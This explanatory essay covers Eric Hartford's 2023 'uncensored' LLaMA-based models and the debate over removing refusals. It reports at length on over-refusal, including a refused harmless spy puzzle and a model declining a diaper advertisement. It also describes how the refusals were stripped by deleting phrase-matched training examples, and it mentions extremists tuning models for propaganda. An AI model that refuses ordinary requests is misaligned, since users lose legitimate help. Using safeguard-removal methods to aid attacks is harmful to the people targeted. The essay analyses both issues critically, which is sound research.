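# Eric Hartford's uncensored models and the 2023 debate over removing refusals

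## What Hartford released in 2023, and where the models' refusals came from

In May 2023, the engineer Eric Hartford published two families of chat models, WizardLM-Uncensored and Wizard-Vicuna-Uncensored, on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models. Other people had built the original models. Hartford took their public training data, deleted the answers in which the AI declined a request or moralized about it, and trained new versions on the rest. People call an open model "uncensored" when someone has trained or altered it to refuse little.

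In *Uncensored Models*, a blog post of 15 May 2023, Hartford explained and defended the method. He accepted that a popular public chatbot should resist dangerous questions, but argued that the values of a model on a person's own computer should be a layer that the user chooses. The post met with enough hostility that two days later, in *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford complained of the "shrill demagoguery" of his human opponents and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 to argue their side instead. The dispute touched on bombs, drugs, erotica and American politics, but it was mainly about whether the company that trained a chatbot or the person running it gets to decide what it refuses to do.

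In *The With Programming Language*, Hartford (2026) described himself as an AI scientist with 25 years of software engineering experience and the creator of the open models Dolphin and Samantha. In March 2023, eight weeks before his post on uncensored models, he was still teaching himself the field by writing a small language model from scratch while following a video lecture.

### How an assistant comes to refuse

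A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. Given a question, it may well continue with more questions, because questions often follow one another in text on the internet. Instruction tuning turns a base model into an assistant through a second, much shorter round of training on pairs of requests and answers. Each step adjusts the model's parameters to make the answer more probable after the request.

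The procedure treats every recorded answer alike, whether it is a solution to the user's problem or an apology for not solving it. If enough requests about weapons or sex are paired with apologies, the tuned model will tend to apologize for such requests too, including ones that weren't in the data. According to Hartford, the model learns how to refuse, when to refuse, and what words to use. Like most people in this debate, he used "alignment" to mean the refusals, cautions and value judgements trained into a chat model. AI researchers generally use the word more broadly, for the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend.

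Training a base model from scratch was far beyond a hobbyist's budget in 2023. LLaMA, a family of base models from Meta, made the hobby possible. Hartford picked it that March because he wanted the most powerful AI he could customize on his own graphics card, and he noted that Meta's licence ruled out commercial use. Open weights are model parameters published for anyone to download, run and modify. LLaMA's weights were not openly available, though a leaked version circulated widely, according to *WizardLM*, an entry in the OSAI Index, a register of how open AI systems are.

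Several groups then tuned LLaMA into assistants, which required tens of thousands of good answers. Writing these by hand is slow and expensive, so the groups took them from OpenAI's models. Vicuna was trained on about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. WizardLM, which Microsoft and Peking University released in April 2023, was trained on 70,000 synthetic pairs of instructions and answers. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, identified their source as gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. Stanford's Alpaca was also trained on answers from an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, though Hartford gave the source as ChatGPT.

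Vicuna picked up ChatGPT's manners along with its knowledge. In a post of 5 April 2023, Hartford published a conversation in which he teased Vicuna about a limerick that did not rhyme. Vicuna apologized and added, irrelevantly, that as a language model it had a knowledge cutoff date of 2021. That was ChatGPT's cutoff, and the line was one of ChatGPT's stock disclaimers. The models' refusals came from ChatGPT in the same way.

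Hartford took his example of an outright refusal from the WizardLM data. In the prompt, the AI is a spy who must get a message past nearby AI systems. The task is to find a way to encode "MEET ME TONIGHT" in the last letter of each of five supplied quotations about success. In the recorded answer, the assistant says it "cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities, including espionage" and adds a reminder to stay within the law.

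This is over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A useful reply would have pointed out that the scheme cannot work, because the message has thirteen letters and five quotations have only five last letters. Probably no human asked the question. The WizardLM team had started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used gpt-3.5-turbo to rewrite prompts into more elaborate ones, a process they called Evol-Instruct. The same OpenAI model therefore seems to have generated both the question about the spy and the lecture that answered it, and anyone who trained on the file taught a new model to repeat the lecture.

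### The earlier filtering of Vicuna

Others had tried to delete the lectures before Hartford did. Vicuna's users had been complaining about them in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Uncensored* since around the start of April 2023. That date is an estimate, based on a participant who had just come across Koala, an assistant that Berkeley researchers announced on 3 April.

Vicuna's censorship came partly from its training. The first commenter there was puzzled, having assumed that it came only from the OpenAI moderation service that checked users' messages in the online demo. Downloading the model leaves out that service, which is a separate program, but includes the refusals learned in training, because they are part of the weights.

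Participants disagreed about why the refusals existed. Some blamed left-wing politics, in language that other participants mocked. Others thought OpenAI was afraid of lawsuits and bad headlines, which is a simpler explanation for a company selling to the public. One user wanted help with fiction and admitted that most people wanted sexual content. The same user had once asked ChatGPT to recommend romances in a Chinese fantasy genre and got a reply criticizing them for sexualizing women.

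As a remedy, they shared a dataset by an anonymous user, anon8231489123, who had removed the conversations containing refusals from a ShareGPT collection. A commenter said this cut the collection from about 100,000 conversations to about 48,000. The same commenter scaled down the training costs that Vicuna's makers had reported and estimated that tuning LLaMA on the smaller set would cost about $96 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $200 for the 13-billion-parameter one, which a single enthusiast could afford.

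A model called vicuna-13b-free was trained on the filtered conversations, but one tester reported that it was "still lecturing me about drugs" and advised seeking help for substance abuse. The tester had a couple of favourite questions about making illegal drugs, which are weak evidence of the model's general behaviour but do show that some of the moralizing survived the filter. Users also complained about what the filter removed. It had dropped the non-English conversations, and a user who had admired Vicuna's German was sorry to lose them. Another guessed that whoever made the filter could not read the refusals in other languages and so removed every conversation in them.

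The data went through several versions. In *sharegpt dataset*, winglian asked for a Vicuna with fewer "as an AI model" replies. Another user pointed to vicuna-13b-free, said it was based on the third version, and recommended waiting for a fourth.

### From the WizardLM dataset to the 30B models

In the post of 5 April, Hartford said he had asked Vicuna's makers to publish its training data so that he could train larger versions and add material. He didn't need to ask for WizardLM's data, because its makers had put both the 70,000 pairs and the training code online.

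He adapted the anonymous user's script to the WizardLM file and published the remaining pairs, about 55,000, as a new dataset. According to its listing, Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM_alpaca_evol_instruct_70k_unfiltered* was last updated on 28 April 2023, so the filtering was finished by then. Hartford's work has since appeared on Hugging Face under the names Cognitive Computations and QuixiAI. The label "unfiltered", which he took from the Vicuna dataset, is confusing because he had just filtered the file. It meant that the refusals had been removed.

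Hartford then trained a new model on the smaller file, rather than trying to remove the refusals from the finished WizardLM. He started from the LLaMA base model, which had never had any instruction tuning, and repeated the original procedure as exactly as he could. If the method works, the new model differs from WizardLM only in what the deleted examples would have taught it. Hartford reported that training the smallest model took perhaps 26 hours on four rented data-centre processors.

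That model, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, was out by 5 May, when TheBloke (2023) began posting a compressed copy of it in *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GPTQ*. TheBloke converted many models made by other people into formats that ran on smaller machines, and copies like these made new releases much easier to run on ordinary hardware. On 8 May Delcos (2023) thanked Hartford in *You're doing gods work son*, telling him that he was "real good, maybe even the best."

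The next size up followed within days. The version history of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored* (2023) starts on 9 May. Hartford then did the same with Wizard-Vicuna, a hybrid that an independent developer had made by combining WizardLM's method of generating data with Vicuna's conversational format. The 13-billion-parameter version existed by 13 May, the date of the first files in TheBloke's *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored-HF* (2023). Hartford last updated the dataset behind it, wizard_vicuna_70k_unfiltered, on 16 May, according to the listing in jay37mack37's *DataSets*, a user's saved collection.

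Hartford published the blog post on 15 May, after releasing at least three of the models. He opened it by saying that many people had been asking how he made them. The post also links to a 30-billion-parameter WizardLM, but the history of Cognitive Computations' *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* (2023) begins on 22 May, so he presumably added that line later. The link text names the 30B model, but the address leads to the 13B one, perhaps because he copied the earlier line and changed only part of it.

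Hartford completed the series with two more Wizard-Vicuna models. In *Wizard Vicuna 7B Uncensored* (2023), the hosting company Featherless dates the smaller model to 18 May. The larger, Cognitive Computations' *Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored* (2023), went up on 30 May. The series took about a month, from the filtered WizardLM dataset to the last of these models.

### What the model cards promised, and under what licence

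Hartford explained his purpose in the model card, or Hugging Face description, for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-13B-Uncensored*. He had removed responses that contained "alignment / moralizing" to produce a WizardLM with no alignment built in, so that people could add alignment "of any sort" separately, for example with an "RLHF LoRA". RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training guided by people's judgements of a model's answers. A LoRA is a small set of extra weights that someone trains separately and then applies to a model. In principle, a church, a school and a games studio could each train one for the same underlying model.

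Hartford called this idea composable alignment. He had described a similar separation in a post of 30 March, which listed eight components of a home-made ChatGPT. The seventh, listed apart from the model and its tuning, was a content moderation system to catch unethical or illegal responses. None of the three models whose cards are quoted here came with such a system, so people who downloaded them got a model with the values taken out and had to find or build the moderation layer themselves.

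In the rest of the card, Hartford warned that an uncensored model "has no guardrails". He said users were responsible for whatever they did with it, as they would be with "a knife, gun, lighter, or car", and that publishing its output was the same as publishing the words themselves. He reused this text on other cards, including those for QuixiAI's *WizardLM-30B-Uncensored* and *Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored*. The latter still gives the intent as "to train a WizardLM".

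Hartford later qualified his claim about guardrails. On 18 June 2023 he uploaded a retrained version of a newer WizardLM (Cognitive Computations, *WizardLM-7B-V1.0-Uncensored*, 2023). On its card he wrote that LLaMA itself had "inherent ethical beliefs", so no model was truly uncensored, and he promised only that this one would be more compliant than the original. The old warning about having no guardrails stayed on the card a few lines further down. It makes sense as a disclaimer telling users not to count on the model to stop them, but as a description of the model's behavior it conflicts with what he had written above it.

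Hartford also did not think that every model should answer everything. Later in May he released Samantha, a companion chatbot with a personality he had designed, and told people, "Don't ask me to uncensor her, she's my daughter, man".

Hartford first labelled WizardLM-7B-Uncensored with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use. He was hardly in a position to grant that permission, because Meta had not licensed LLaMA for commercial use and WizardLM's makers restricted their model to academic research. The label may have come from WizardLM's software code, which its makers did release under Apache 2.0. On 11 May, Ezi (2023), in *update license*, proposed replacing "apache-2.0" with "other" and gave no reason. The model's page has carried "other" since, but a copy uploaded on 7 May, 4bit's *WizardLM-7B-uncensored-GPTQ* (2023), kept the Apache label.

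## How the refusals were filtered out, and what remained

Hartford used a script to search the 70,000 examples in the WizardLM data and delete each one whose answer contained a phrase from a list, such as "I cannot assist". The script did not check what the user had asked or whether the answer was good. Hartford said he wanted to remove as many refusals and biased answers as possible, then repeat WizardLM's training on the remaining examples.

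For these models, "uncensored" meant that they had gone through this procedure. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the tuning data contained no refusals, that the finished model never refused, or that it had no values or political bias, though readers could easily take the word to mean any of these.

### What the phrase list deleted

On 23 May 2023, eight days after Hartford's post, Willison compared the two files to find what Hartford had removed. He loaded them into a database, computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a text) for every instruction, and marked each instruction in the original whose hash was missing from Hartford's version. The original had 70,000 rows and Hartford's had 54,974. Willison's query marked 15,026 rows, or 21.5% of the original. That equals the difference in row counts, so Hartford seems to have deleted rows without adding any or rewording the instructions.

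Willison then looked at random samples of ten deleted rows and soon found some that seemed to have been deleted by accident. In one, the user told ChatGPT to detect the most frequent digit in a given text and added a stray remark that the answer was 1041, but didn't include the text. ChatGPT apologized, said it couldn't answer without the text, and asked for it. That was the right response, and nothing in the exchange was dangerous or preachy, but the row was deleted because the answer began with "I'm sorry," which was on the list of phrases.

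When Willison found the script, he saw that the list also included "respectful", "morally" and "I am an". The script would therefore delete advice on writing a respectful letter of complaint, or a story whose narrator says "I am an astronaut".

The file sizes suggest that the filter deleted many full answers along with the refusals. The original file took up 130 megabytes and Hartford's version 95, so the deleted rows averaged about 2.3 kilobytes each, against 1.7 for the rows he kept. If most of the deleted answers had been short refusals, those rows should have been smaller than average, unless their instructions were unusually long. Long answers have more chances to contain a listed phrase, so the filter probably caught many that just happened to use one or included a moral remark. Nobody seems to have counted how many were real refusals. The 21.5% is the share of answers that matched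 the list, and the share that ChatGPT refused must have been lower, unless it often refused in words the list didn't cover.

The mistaken deletions matter because WizardLM-Uncensored was supposed to differ from WizardLM only in its refusals. Training on the answer about the missing text would have taught a model to notice when something was missing and ask for it. A model trained on fewer such answers may be more likely to make something up. Neither Hartford nor Willison tested for this.

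Hartford cut the Wizard-Vicuna data much more heavily. The developer George Sung, who used it to tune a different base model, described it as 70,000 conversations pruned to around 35,000. Sung believed the conversations came from ShareGPT, but that is probably a mistake. According to SourcePulse's *WizardVicunaLM by melodysdreamj*, a summary of the project that produced the data, the project's developer used ChatGPT to expand WizardLM-style instructions into conversations of several turns.

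The longer format may explain why the script removed half the data instead of a fifth. Each example was a whole conversation, and the script removed all of it if a listed phrase appeared anywhere. If each answer had a 21.5% chance of a match, as in the WizardLM data, and the matches were independent, the script would remove 52% of conversations with three answers. The real matches were surely not independent, since a user who gets one refusal often gets another, but this rough estimate is consistent with losing half the data. By removing whole conversations, the script also discarded many good answers along with the bad ones.

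Some refusals must have survived too, as some of the moralizing had in vicuna-13b-free. A phrase list catches only the phrases its maker thought of, and ChatGPT could word a refusal in many other ways.

### How the finished models behaved

Hartford offered little evidence that his models refused less. In the blog post, he suggested one test prompt, a request for obscene insults, and quoted ChatGPT's polite refusal. He promised that readers would find WizardLM-Uncensored "much more compliant".

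That may well be true, but a comparison with ChatGPT can't isolate the effect of the filter, because ChatGPT is a different model with different training. The natural comparison is the original WizardLM, trained with the deleted rows left in. No published benchmark seems to have measured the refusals of WizardLM against those of its uncensored version. The model card for QuixiAI's Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored lists seven scores from a public leaderboard, with an average of 49.52, but they cover things like school science, common sense and arithmetic, and none measures refusal. The card also doesn't give the original model's scores, so it can't show whether losing half the data made the model worse at anything.

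In 2023, a reporter ran a slightly broader test for 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI*, putting several offensive or dangerous questions to ChatGPT, WizardLM-7B-Uncensored and Dolphin, a later Hartford model built on Meta's Llama 2. ChatGPT declined them. Dolphin answered a question about suicide with a warning and a hotline number, and gave a harmful answer only when the reporter insisted. When asked to plan the persecution of a religious minority, it first explained what was wrong with the request, then offered some ideas under pressure. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored answered the same question with a plan about undocumented immigrants, which looks more like a mistake than a moral objection.

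One reporter asked only a handful of questions, so the answers can't establish a refusal rate, but they do show that a model released as uncensored could still object before it complied. The source of Dolphin's objections is harder to determine, because its base model and tuning data both differed from those of the WizardLM series.

### Refusals in the base model

One possible source of the remaining refusals is the base model, which Hartford's filtering did not change. He had said that open models learn to refuse from their tuning data, and many researchers assumed the same. This seemed obvious because a model trained only to predict internet text has no instructions to refuse anything.

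*Base LLMs refuse too*, posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2024, tested this by giving 100 harmful requests to three base models and to their chat versions. A response counted as a refusal if it began with a stock phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and the chat models 90%. Like Hartford's filtering, which worked in a similar way, this method can miss refusals that are worded differently. The researchers expected it to miss some, especially from base models, whose wording is less predictable.

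One of the three, LLaMA 7B, was the base model for WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, and it refused about half of the requests. According to the post, Meta trained it on data from before ChatGPT, so the refusals can't have come from ChatGPT's conversations. The researchers had also left out the introductory text that normally tells Vicuna, LLaMA's chat version, to act as a polite assistant.

A text predictor can refuse because refusing is a plausible continuation. If the text so far looks like a harmful request to an assistant, the next line may well be an assistant declining. A participant in the discussion under the post suggested more simply that people on the internet constantly write that they are sorry, they can't help, or they don't know how. That fits LLaMA quite well. Its refusals, which the researchers called "incompetent refusals", were short and blunt, and it often said it didn't understand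 the request or couldn't do it.

A base model's refusal rate also depends heavily on how the prompt is framed. Pythia 12B, another base model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the researchers only labelled the two speakers as user and assistant. When they added Vicuna's introductory text about a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though its refusals were again often claims that it lacked the ability. Hartford's later models used Vicuna-style prompts that included a line about being a helpful AI assistant, which may have made them more likely to refuse too.

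These results undermine only part of Hartford's explanation. Vicuna's refusals were long and moralistic, while LLaMA's were curt, so the lectures he complained about probably did come from ChatGPT through the tuning data. The researchers also compared the internal activity that accompanies refusal in base models and their chat versions. The two matched closely in newer models from Google and Alibaba, as if tuning had only strengthened something already there. The match was poorer for LLaMA, where tuning seemed to have changed more. The comparison is a little unreliable because LLaMA was a weak model that sometimes just repeated the instruction.

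Newer base models differ widely. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, Peng, Rong and colleagues (2026) put 200 harmful requests directly to three such models, and then to their instruction- and safety-tuned versions.

| Model | Refused before tuning | Refused after tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.5% | 100% | 2.5 points |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 96% | 48.5 points |
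| Ministral-3-8B | 29.5% | 85.5% | 56 points |

The claim that refusals come from the tuning data is wrong for this Qwen model and mostly right for Ministral. The LLaMA figure is close to the one for the 2023 model, but the requests and test conditions were different, so it doesn't show that LLaMA stayed the same.

A recent base model might refuse more than the LLaMA of 2023 for several reasons. The internet now contains many ChatGPT conversations, including refusals, and these end up in the training text. Some developers also include material in pretraining that used to be saved for later stages of training. Commenters on the LessWrong post quoted Alibaba's Qwen2 report, which describes adding instruction data to the pretraining text and using earlier Qwen models to write some of it. Google's Gemma 2 report describes filtering out unsafe text. Peng and colleagues also cited data filtering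 and deliberate safety examples as likely causes, though they didn't test either.

*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) shows that developers can deliberately make a base model safer through its pretraining text. The researchers trained their own base models, some with passages of safety reflection mixed into that text, and tested them before any tuning. Attempts to draw out harmful text succeeded 9.89% of the time with the ordinary model, but only 2.92% and 1.01% of the time with two versions trained on the reflections. The researchers also found over-refusal in SafeLM, an earlier model with safety built into its pretraining. It refused to describe a trip to Japan in a Shakespearean style, on the grounds that the style was not appropriate, and declined to design an advertisement for diapers because they are a children's product. Both requests came from Alpaca's instructions, which WizardLM's makers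 had used as their starting point. If habits like these come from pretraining, deleting apologies from the tuning data does not remove their source.

Hartford's recipe would not necessarily fail on such a model. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) studied how the first few words of a base model's response affect the rest. When they made the base model Olmo-3-7B start with an apology, it tended to refuse harmless and harmful requests alike. When they made it start with a word of agreement, it refused less and gave more harmful answers. They linked the different openings to different kinds of training text. Both behaviours were present in the same base model, and the opening words strongly influenced which one appeared.

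This suggests why Hartford's method could work on LLaMA even though LLaMA could already produce refusals. Training on 54,974 answers, none of which contains "I'm sorry," should make that opening less likely and a cooperative one more likely. The model would still be able to refuse, but would do so less often. On this account, the helpful answers Hartford kept contributed as much as the deletions.

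### Values and bias

Hartford had wanted to remove biased answers as well as refusals, but a phrase list is close to useless for finding bias, which has no stock wording. He thought ChatGPT leaned liberal and progressive, but an essay on taxation could lean that way throughout without containing any phrase on the list. All 54,974 answers he kept still came from an OpenAI model. Deleting answers that contain "respectful" or "morally" also tilts the data away from discussion of how people ought to treat each other, so what is left isn't neutral.

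The 404 Media test included a question that assumed a racist claim about intelligence was true. ChatGPT declined to answer. Two of Hartford's models, both called uncensored, gave opposite answers. WizardLM-7B-Uncensored called the subject controversial and then said there was "some evidence" for the claim, while Dolphin rejected it as unsupported by research. Any answer to such a question has to take some position on it, and removing the refusals only makes that position visible.

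Hartford seems to have accepted part of this within weeks. On the card for cognitivecomputations' *WizardLM-13B-V1.0-Uncensored*, he wrote that the filtered data was "intended to reduce refusals, avoidance, and bias", which is a much more modest aim than having no alignment built in. He repeated his remark about LLaMA's "inherent ethical beliefs" on that card and on the one for *WizardLM 1.0 Uncensored Llama2 13b*, which was built on Meta's next base model.

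The word "beliefs" overstates what the model showed, since it often just said it didn't know how to do what the user asked. But Hartford was right that the base model contributes something of its own. Defending his models to 404 Media, he said that "the information is already in the base model" and that he was only separating alignment from instruction tuning. The base model learned its attitudes from the same text as its information, and his filter didn't affect either. His explanation on the model cards also omits ChatGPT's influence, which remained in every answer he kept.

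## The case for models without built-in alignment, and the objections

Hartford began his defence by conceding that OpenAI's alignment was "actually pretty good" for general purposes, and that popular chatbots on the web should resist dangerous questions. He noted that refusals also give the company behind the service political, legal and public-relations protection. He accepted refusals in ChatGPT, but gave four arguments for wanting other models without them.

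The case against Hartford's position survives mostly in scattered comments, and the most orderly version is one he asked GPT-4 to write. He then asked GPT-4 for a counter-rebuttal. Hartford found that "both sides have validity" but that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct." Because GPT-4 argued both sides on request, its authorship lends no authority to either, and both texts have to be judged on their merits.

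### A model for every group

Hartford argued that no single alignment is correct for everyone, because people disagree about values both between countries and within them. Even if one were, he saw no reason to expect it to be OpenAI's. He concluded that every demographic and interest group deserves its own model, and gave Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims as examples.

The argument assumes that refusals reflect somebody's values, and sometimes they do. As evidence, Hartford said that ChatGPT leaned left, linking to the Brookings Institution, Fox News, the New York Post and a technology site. A commenter under the post mocked him for citing Fox News. Better evidence has appeared since. Slashdot's *New Free Speech Concern* summarizes an Associated Press report on a study by Meta's Oversight Board, which asked ten commercial models to write pamphlets criticizing political leaders.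 The models were more than twice as likely to refuse if the leader or government was restrictive. Claude, for example, declined to criticize China's leader, Thailand's king or Saudi Arabia's crown prince. This differs from the American progressive bias Hartford had in mind, but it supports his broader point that a refusal can favour one side in politics.

Interest groups include extremists, however, and GPT-4's rebuttal included the question of what would happen if a hate group wanted a model. Some extremists were already trying to get one. *‘RedPilled AI’* (Siegel, 2023), an article for the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, describes how users of the forum 4chan altered LLaMA within two weeks of its leak. They made it produce antisemitic conspiracy theories, and used it and another company's chatbot service to create characters that caricatured Black people and young liberals.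 Siegel, then a master's student, also named Wizard-Vicuna as an "entirely uncensored" model that could advise people on joining Islamic State, but gave no transcript or test to support this.

The 4chan chatbots came before Hartford's models, so their makers did not need his help. They are still a problem for his argument because they are what he recommended, models that a group has adapted to its own values. GPT-4's counter-rebuttal was that the police should deal with extremists and that restricting the tool might suppress free speech. That is a reasonable answer for propaganda, much of which is legal in the United States anyway, but a weaker one for help with an attack, since the police may arrive too late.

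Disagreement between groups about values is a reason to have many alignments, but it doesn't follow that there should be a model with none. The groups Hartford listed also agree about a good deal. A Christian model and a Muslim model would presumably both refuse to help build a bomb, and Hartford said that spreading such instructions was "not a worthy goal." His premises are compatible with every model sharing a few refusals and the rest being a free choice. To answer this objection, he has to rely on his fourth argument, that people need a model with no alignment in order to add their own.

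A reader of the post raised another objection by asking whether removing biased answers would just give the model Hartford's bias instead. None of the replies shown under the post answers the question.

### Fiction, erotica and curiosity

Hartford also argued that alignment interferes with legitimate work and play. Novels have evil characters who do evil things, as in his example, *Game of Thrones*. Erotic roleplay is legal, and a person may want to know how a bomb works without intending to make one. Aligned models often refuse such requests, so he concluded that people need models that will answer them.

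One could instead train models to refuse more carefully. Kim and Kim (2026) tested one way to do this in *Refuse without Refusal*. The answers used in safety training usually start with a stock apology and then give a reason for refusing. Kim and Kim tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety answers were written. They then asked the models harmful questions and harmless ones that sound harmful (their example is "How do I blow up a balloon?"). The results for Llama-3.1-8B, on two sets of each kind of question, were as follows.

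| Safety answers used in training | Harmless questions answered | Harmful questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Apology and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

Leaving out the apology made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions, and it still declined nearly all the harmful ones. Kim and Kim think the repeated apology teaches a model to react to alarming words rather than to what the user wants. But the model's compliance with harmful requests rose a little on one of the two sets, and a Mistral model's rose by three and six points on the two sets. Performance on general tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed.

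Hartford similarly searched for "I'm sorry", but he deleted the whole example, whereas Kim and Kim kept the explanation. He might object even more to their model's refusals, since they consist only of explanation. When asked how to blow up a house, the model replied that this was illegal and dangerous and recommended professional help.

The objection therefore succeeds for requests like the spy puzzle in the WizardLM data, because a developer can cut over-refusal sharply and keep most refusals. It is weaker against Hartford's own examples. A company may refuse to write torture scenes or erotica as a matter of policy, not because the request happens to share a few words with something objectionable, and better training would only make the model apply that policy more accurately. The curious person's question about bombs is harder still, because a bomber could type the same words.

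Some people have professional reasons to want harmful answers. Noam Schwartz, who runs an AI security company, said in the NPR story *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) that models without guardrails help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a terrorism researcher, said police might use one to simulate an attack. These are stronger reasons than idle curiosity, but they justify giving such models to people with those jobs without showing that everyone should be able to download one.

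Hartford's reply, as far as he gave one, was that erotic roleplay is legitimate "regardless of whether you approve of such things." This shifts the question from which uses are good to who gets to decide, the subject of his next argument.

### "It's my computer"

Hartford wrote that the issue was "about ownership and control." He argued that a model running on his computer is his, just as his toaster and car are. The toaster toasts when he wants and the car drives where he wants, so the model should answer his questions and not argue with him.

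GPT-4's rebuttal was that AI, unlike a toaster, can have far-reaching effects on society. But Hartford also compared the model to a knife, a lighter and a car, which can hurt other people. These are better comparisons, but they don't support his conclusion. A car's owner may not drive it into a crowd, and in most countries must pass a test before driving at all. If a model is like a car, its owner may use it freely within rules that protect other people, and some of those rules may apply before anything has gone wrong.

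Hartford answered, on his blog and on the QuixiAI model cards, that users are responsible for how they use the models. GPT-4's counter-rebuttal also recommended educating users and punishing misuse, but misuse can be punished only if someone discovers it. Michigan Public pointed out that open models run on people's own machines without an internet connection, and that their developers cannot see what anyone asks. This helps people with private questions, but it also makes misuse harder to trace.

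The ownership argument, if it works, may give Hartford the right to retrain a model on his own computer and ask it whatever he likes. But he also published the model for strangers to download, and owning a computer does not settle whether that was wise. To defend publication, he needs the other arguments or a claim about what other people would lose if the model were not available.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote software that removes refusals from open models, also called AI models tools in comments to NPR, but was more worried about power. Weidmann said that a very small number of companies decide what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay powerful forever. A commenter on Hartford's blog had made the point more crudely by adapting the slogan about guns, writing that if uncensored AI is outlawed, only outlaws and corrupt governments will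 have it. This is a better reason for publishing models than the toaster comparison, but its strength depends on how much power an unrestricted model gives its user, and more power also makes the model more dangerous to give to everybody.

Hartford later described the principle a little differently. "I do not oppose alignment," he told 404 Media. He thought service providers should handle it, so that Catholic community services, Planned Parenthood, Disney and Chick-fil-A could each have their own AI. A visitor to Disney's chatbot would then have no more say than a user of ChatGPT. The two positions are consistent if whoever runs the model chooses its values, whether that is a user at home or a company on a public website. That rule also explains why he could approve of OpenAI's refusals on OpenAI's own service.

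### Whether a chosen alignment needs an unaligned model

In the last and most technical of his four arguments, Hartford wrote that to build composable alignment, "one must start with an unaligned instruct model", because otherwise there is nothing to build the alignment on. He wanted an assistant that follows instructions but has no values of its own.

Hartford's claim that custom alignment must start from an unaligned instruction-tuned model is too strong. Kim and Kim started from base models and taught them to follow instructions and decline harmful requests in the same round of training. A church with its own views could do the same with its own examples. It could also take an aligned assistant and train it further. LoRA, the small set of added weights that Hartford suggested for the purpose, lets people stack one round of tuning on another.

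A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. Instruction tuning is the same tedious job for everybody, so it makes sense for one person to do it once and for each group to add only its own requirements. But an unaligned model is mostly useful to people who want fewer restrictions than the aligned one has. A school that wants a stricter chatbot loses little by starting from one that already refuses a lot, while a publisher of erotic games would first have to undo those refusals and would much rather start from Hartford's model.

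Researchers have since built several versions of the layer, or at least the mechanism for it. *Too Helpful, Too Harmless, Too Honest or Just Right?* (2025) comes closest to Hartford's description. It presents three small modules for Meta's LLaMA-2, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The researchers trained them separately and kept them outside the model, so that a user can combine them in different proportions when the model runs. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), the researchers instead copied a model's bottom layer and trained the copy for alignment. Adding more copies brought no significant improvement.

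Ekin, Choi and Jie (2026), in *LARA*, added seven separately trained behaviours to one small model with 1.5 billion parameters, without changing the model itself. One was trained on preferences, a common way of instilling values. Together, the seven took up about 33 megabytes, about 1% of the roughly 3 gigabytes the model would need at two bytes per parameter. Hartford was right that a layer like this could be small and require few resources.

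Hartford, though, imagined a market in values, with one layer for Democrats and another for Muslims. Modules for helpfulness and honesty don't show that such a market exists, because nearly everyone shares those aims. The LLaMA-2 modules also allow "behavioral negation", which means that a user can apply a module in reverse as well as leave it out. On a private computer, then, a harmlessness layer restrains only people who choose to keep it. It can restrain the public when a company runs the model and controls the layers, and Hartford had already agreed that restraints were a good idea in that case.

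### Inevitability and what the base model already knows

Hartford made two further claims that, if true, would weaken the objections to all four arguments. He wrote that "even Google knows this is inevitable", and he told 404 Media that the information was already in the base model.

The first claim links to SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a leaked memo by a Google researcher. The memo argued that open models were quickly catching up with those of Google and OpenAI, now that someone could tune a personal AI on a laptop in an evening. It described responsible release as obsolete rather than solved, because whole websites offered image models with no restrictions, "and text is not far behind." It called a company's control over how people used its models "a fiction", since anyone with a forbidden purpose could pick a free model instead.

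The memo supports Hartford, but SemiAnalysis introduced it as one Google employee's opinion and added that its own staff disagreed with it. The author was right that unrestricted text models would soon be available, and Hartford's own releases helped make that prediction come true. The author also expected that people would not pay for a restricted model once free, unrestricted ones were comparable in quality, and this forecast has been less accurate. In 2026 the best-known chatbots still refuse some requests, according to Michigan Public, which also cited an estimate that open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones.

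Inevitability is a poor justification for releasing uncensored models. If they were coming anyway, Hartford bears less of the blame for any harm, because a person who wanted one would soon have found another. But that does not make the models good, and their arrival in May 2023 rather than a year or two later may still have mattered.

Hartford argues that removing refusals adds no dangerous knowledge, because LLaMA had already learned from its training text whatever the uncensored model can explain. A commenter on Hugging Face similarly observed that a raw LLaMA model just continues a text and so was "unethical" to begin with. Hartford's claim is broadly true, but instruction tuning exists because the knowledge in a base model is hard to get at. An assistant that answers questions, explains difficult steps and responds to follow-up questions is more useful than a text predictor, including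 for harmful purposes.

Hunter, a terrorism researcher, was less concerned about information than about encouragement. Hunter told NPR that it was jarring to see the "bubbly persona" of some models that people had stripped of their refusals praise the idea of making a bomb, and that a lonely user might find that persuasive. A base model doesn't act as a cheerful companion by default. Developers can also remove dangerous information before training. Michigan Public reported early research in which filtering material on biological weapons out of the training text reduced harmful answers. The argument that the information is "already in the base model" would not apply to a model trained this way.

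### The backlash

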